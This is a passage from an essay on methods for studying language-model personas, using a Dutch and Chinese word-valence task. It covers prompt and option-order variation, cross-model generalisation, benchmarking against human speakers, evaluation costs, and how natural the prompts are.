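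The order of the options should also vary, since a model may favour whichever comes first. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 gave six judgments per case in both conditions. Agreement was 60.9% when all six used the same prompt and 62.5% when half of them were used to vary the order, a small gain that required no extra judgments.

Testing several models shows whether a result is specific to one of them. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of 57 persona attributes in seven models, each before and after post-training. They used the changes in one model to predict the changes in another, adjusting for overall strength. In 40 of 42 attempts, this worked less well than assuming that post-training had strengthened or weakened every attribute's effect by the same factor. The details of how one model responds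 to personas are therefore a poor guide to how another will respond.

The number of models an experiment needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* distinguishes conclusions about particular models from conclusions about competent models in general. An experiment on Llama and Qwen can support conclusions about those two models without treating the differences between them as error. If the claim is about competent models in general, Llama and Qwen are a sample of only two.

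### Human speakers as the benchmark

None of these controls shows that a model answers like real people. Zhou and colleagues found that choosing the version of a model that responds more strongly to personas can make its survey answers less human-like. To test this resemblance, a psycholinguist needs Dutch and Chinese speakers to respond to the same words, with the same options and, as far as possible, the same instructions.

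The comparison with human data should include the difference between the groups as well as each group's average. Suppose that Dutch speakers call 45% of nasal-initial words positive and Chinese speakers call 55% positive. One model gives 50% for both personas, so it is only 5 points from each group but shows no effect of native language. Another gives 65% and 75%, which is 20 points too high for both groups but reproduces the 10-point difference. Researchers who compared only the averages would prefer the first model, although the second is more useful for studying the effect of native language.

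*Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) describes a study of 11 interventions and 59,508 participants in which how well a model matched people's answers could differ from how well it matched the effects of the interventions. Prompt changes that made the model's answers more realistic did not reliably improve its match to the effects.

The right human group may be hard to find. Few Dutch adults know no English, and those few will differ from other Dutch people in age and schooling, the same problem the persona has. Dutch people who know no Chinese are much easier to recruit and are more relevant for the valence task.

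### The cost of doing it properly

This design requires a manageable number of replies. The five versions above, in two instruction languages with 640 answers each, require 6,400 one-word replies per model for one item language. Yuan and colleagues' experiment, with two tasks and five conditions, would have taken about 6,240 per model if the valence task had 600 words. Using three item languages would triple the number of replies, but using 20 wordings does not increase it, because the 640 answers are split among them.

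Statistical methods can further reduce the computation needed. *GYROval* describes one, PromptEval, which tests only some combinations of template and question and predicts the rest. It estimated the spread of a model's scores over 100 prompt templates using only as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. It was designed for benchmark scores, so researchers would have to check that it also works for differences between personas.

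Most of the money pays for people to write 20 wordings of each version and translate them, and for Dutch speakers to check that the meaning hasn't changed. Collecting answers from people costs even more. A researcher who can't afford this can still run a small experiment, but should claim only that one prompt changed one model's answers.

The other objection is that controlled prompts are unnatural. Nobody would ordinarily tell a chatbot that it likes no colour except green, and an English instruction to a persona that speaks only Dutch seems contradictory. A model might respond to the oddness instead of the persona. Lin notes that identical prompts can introduce a linguistic or cultural bias, but adapting them to each group gives up some experimental control.

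But the ordinary instruction isn't natural either, since people rarely announce that they speak no other language. It also isn't obvious that a more natural prompt must be less controlled. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) question this trade-off in experiments on people and point out that there is little systematic evidence about it.

If a prompt is equally odd in every condition, the oddness mostly cancels out when the experimenter compares the conditions. Writing the instruction in English is a harder problem, because it is odder for the monolingual persona than for the bilingual one. One solution is to describe the speaker in the third person, as in "The following answers come from a woman who speaks only Dutch". A narrator can write this in English without implying that the woman could read it. The experimenter can include both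 second-person and third-person forms and test whether the persona's effect differs between them.
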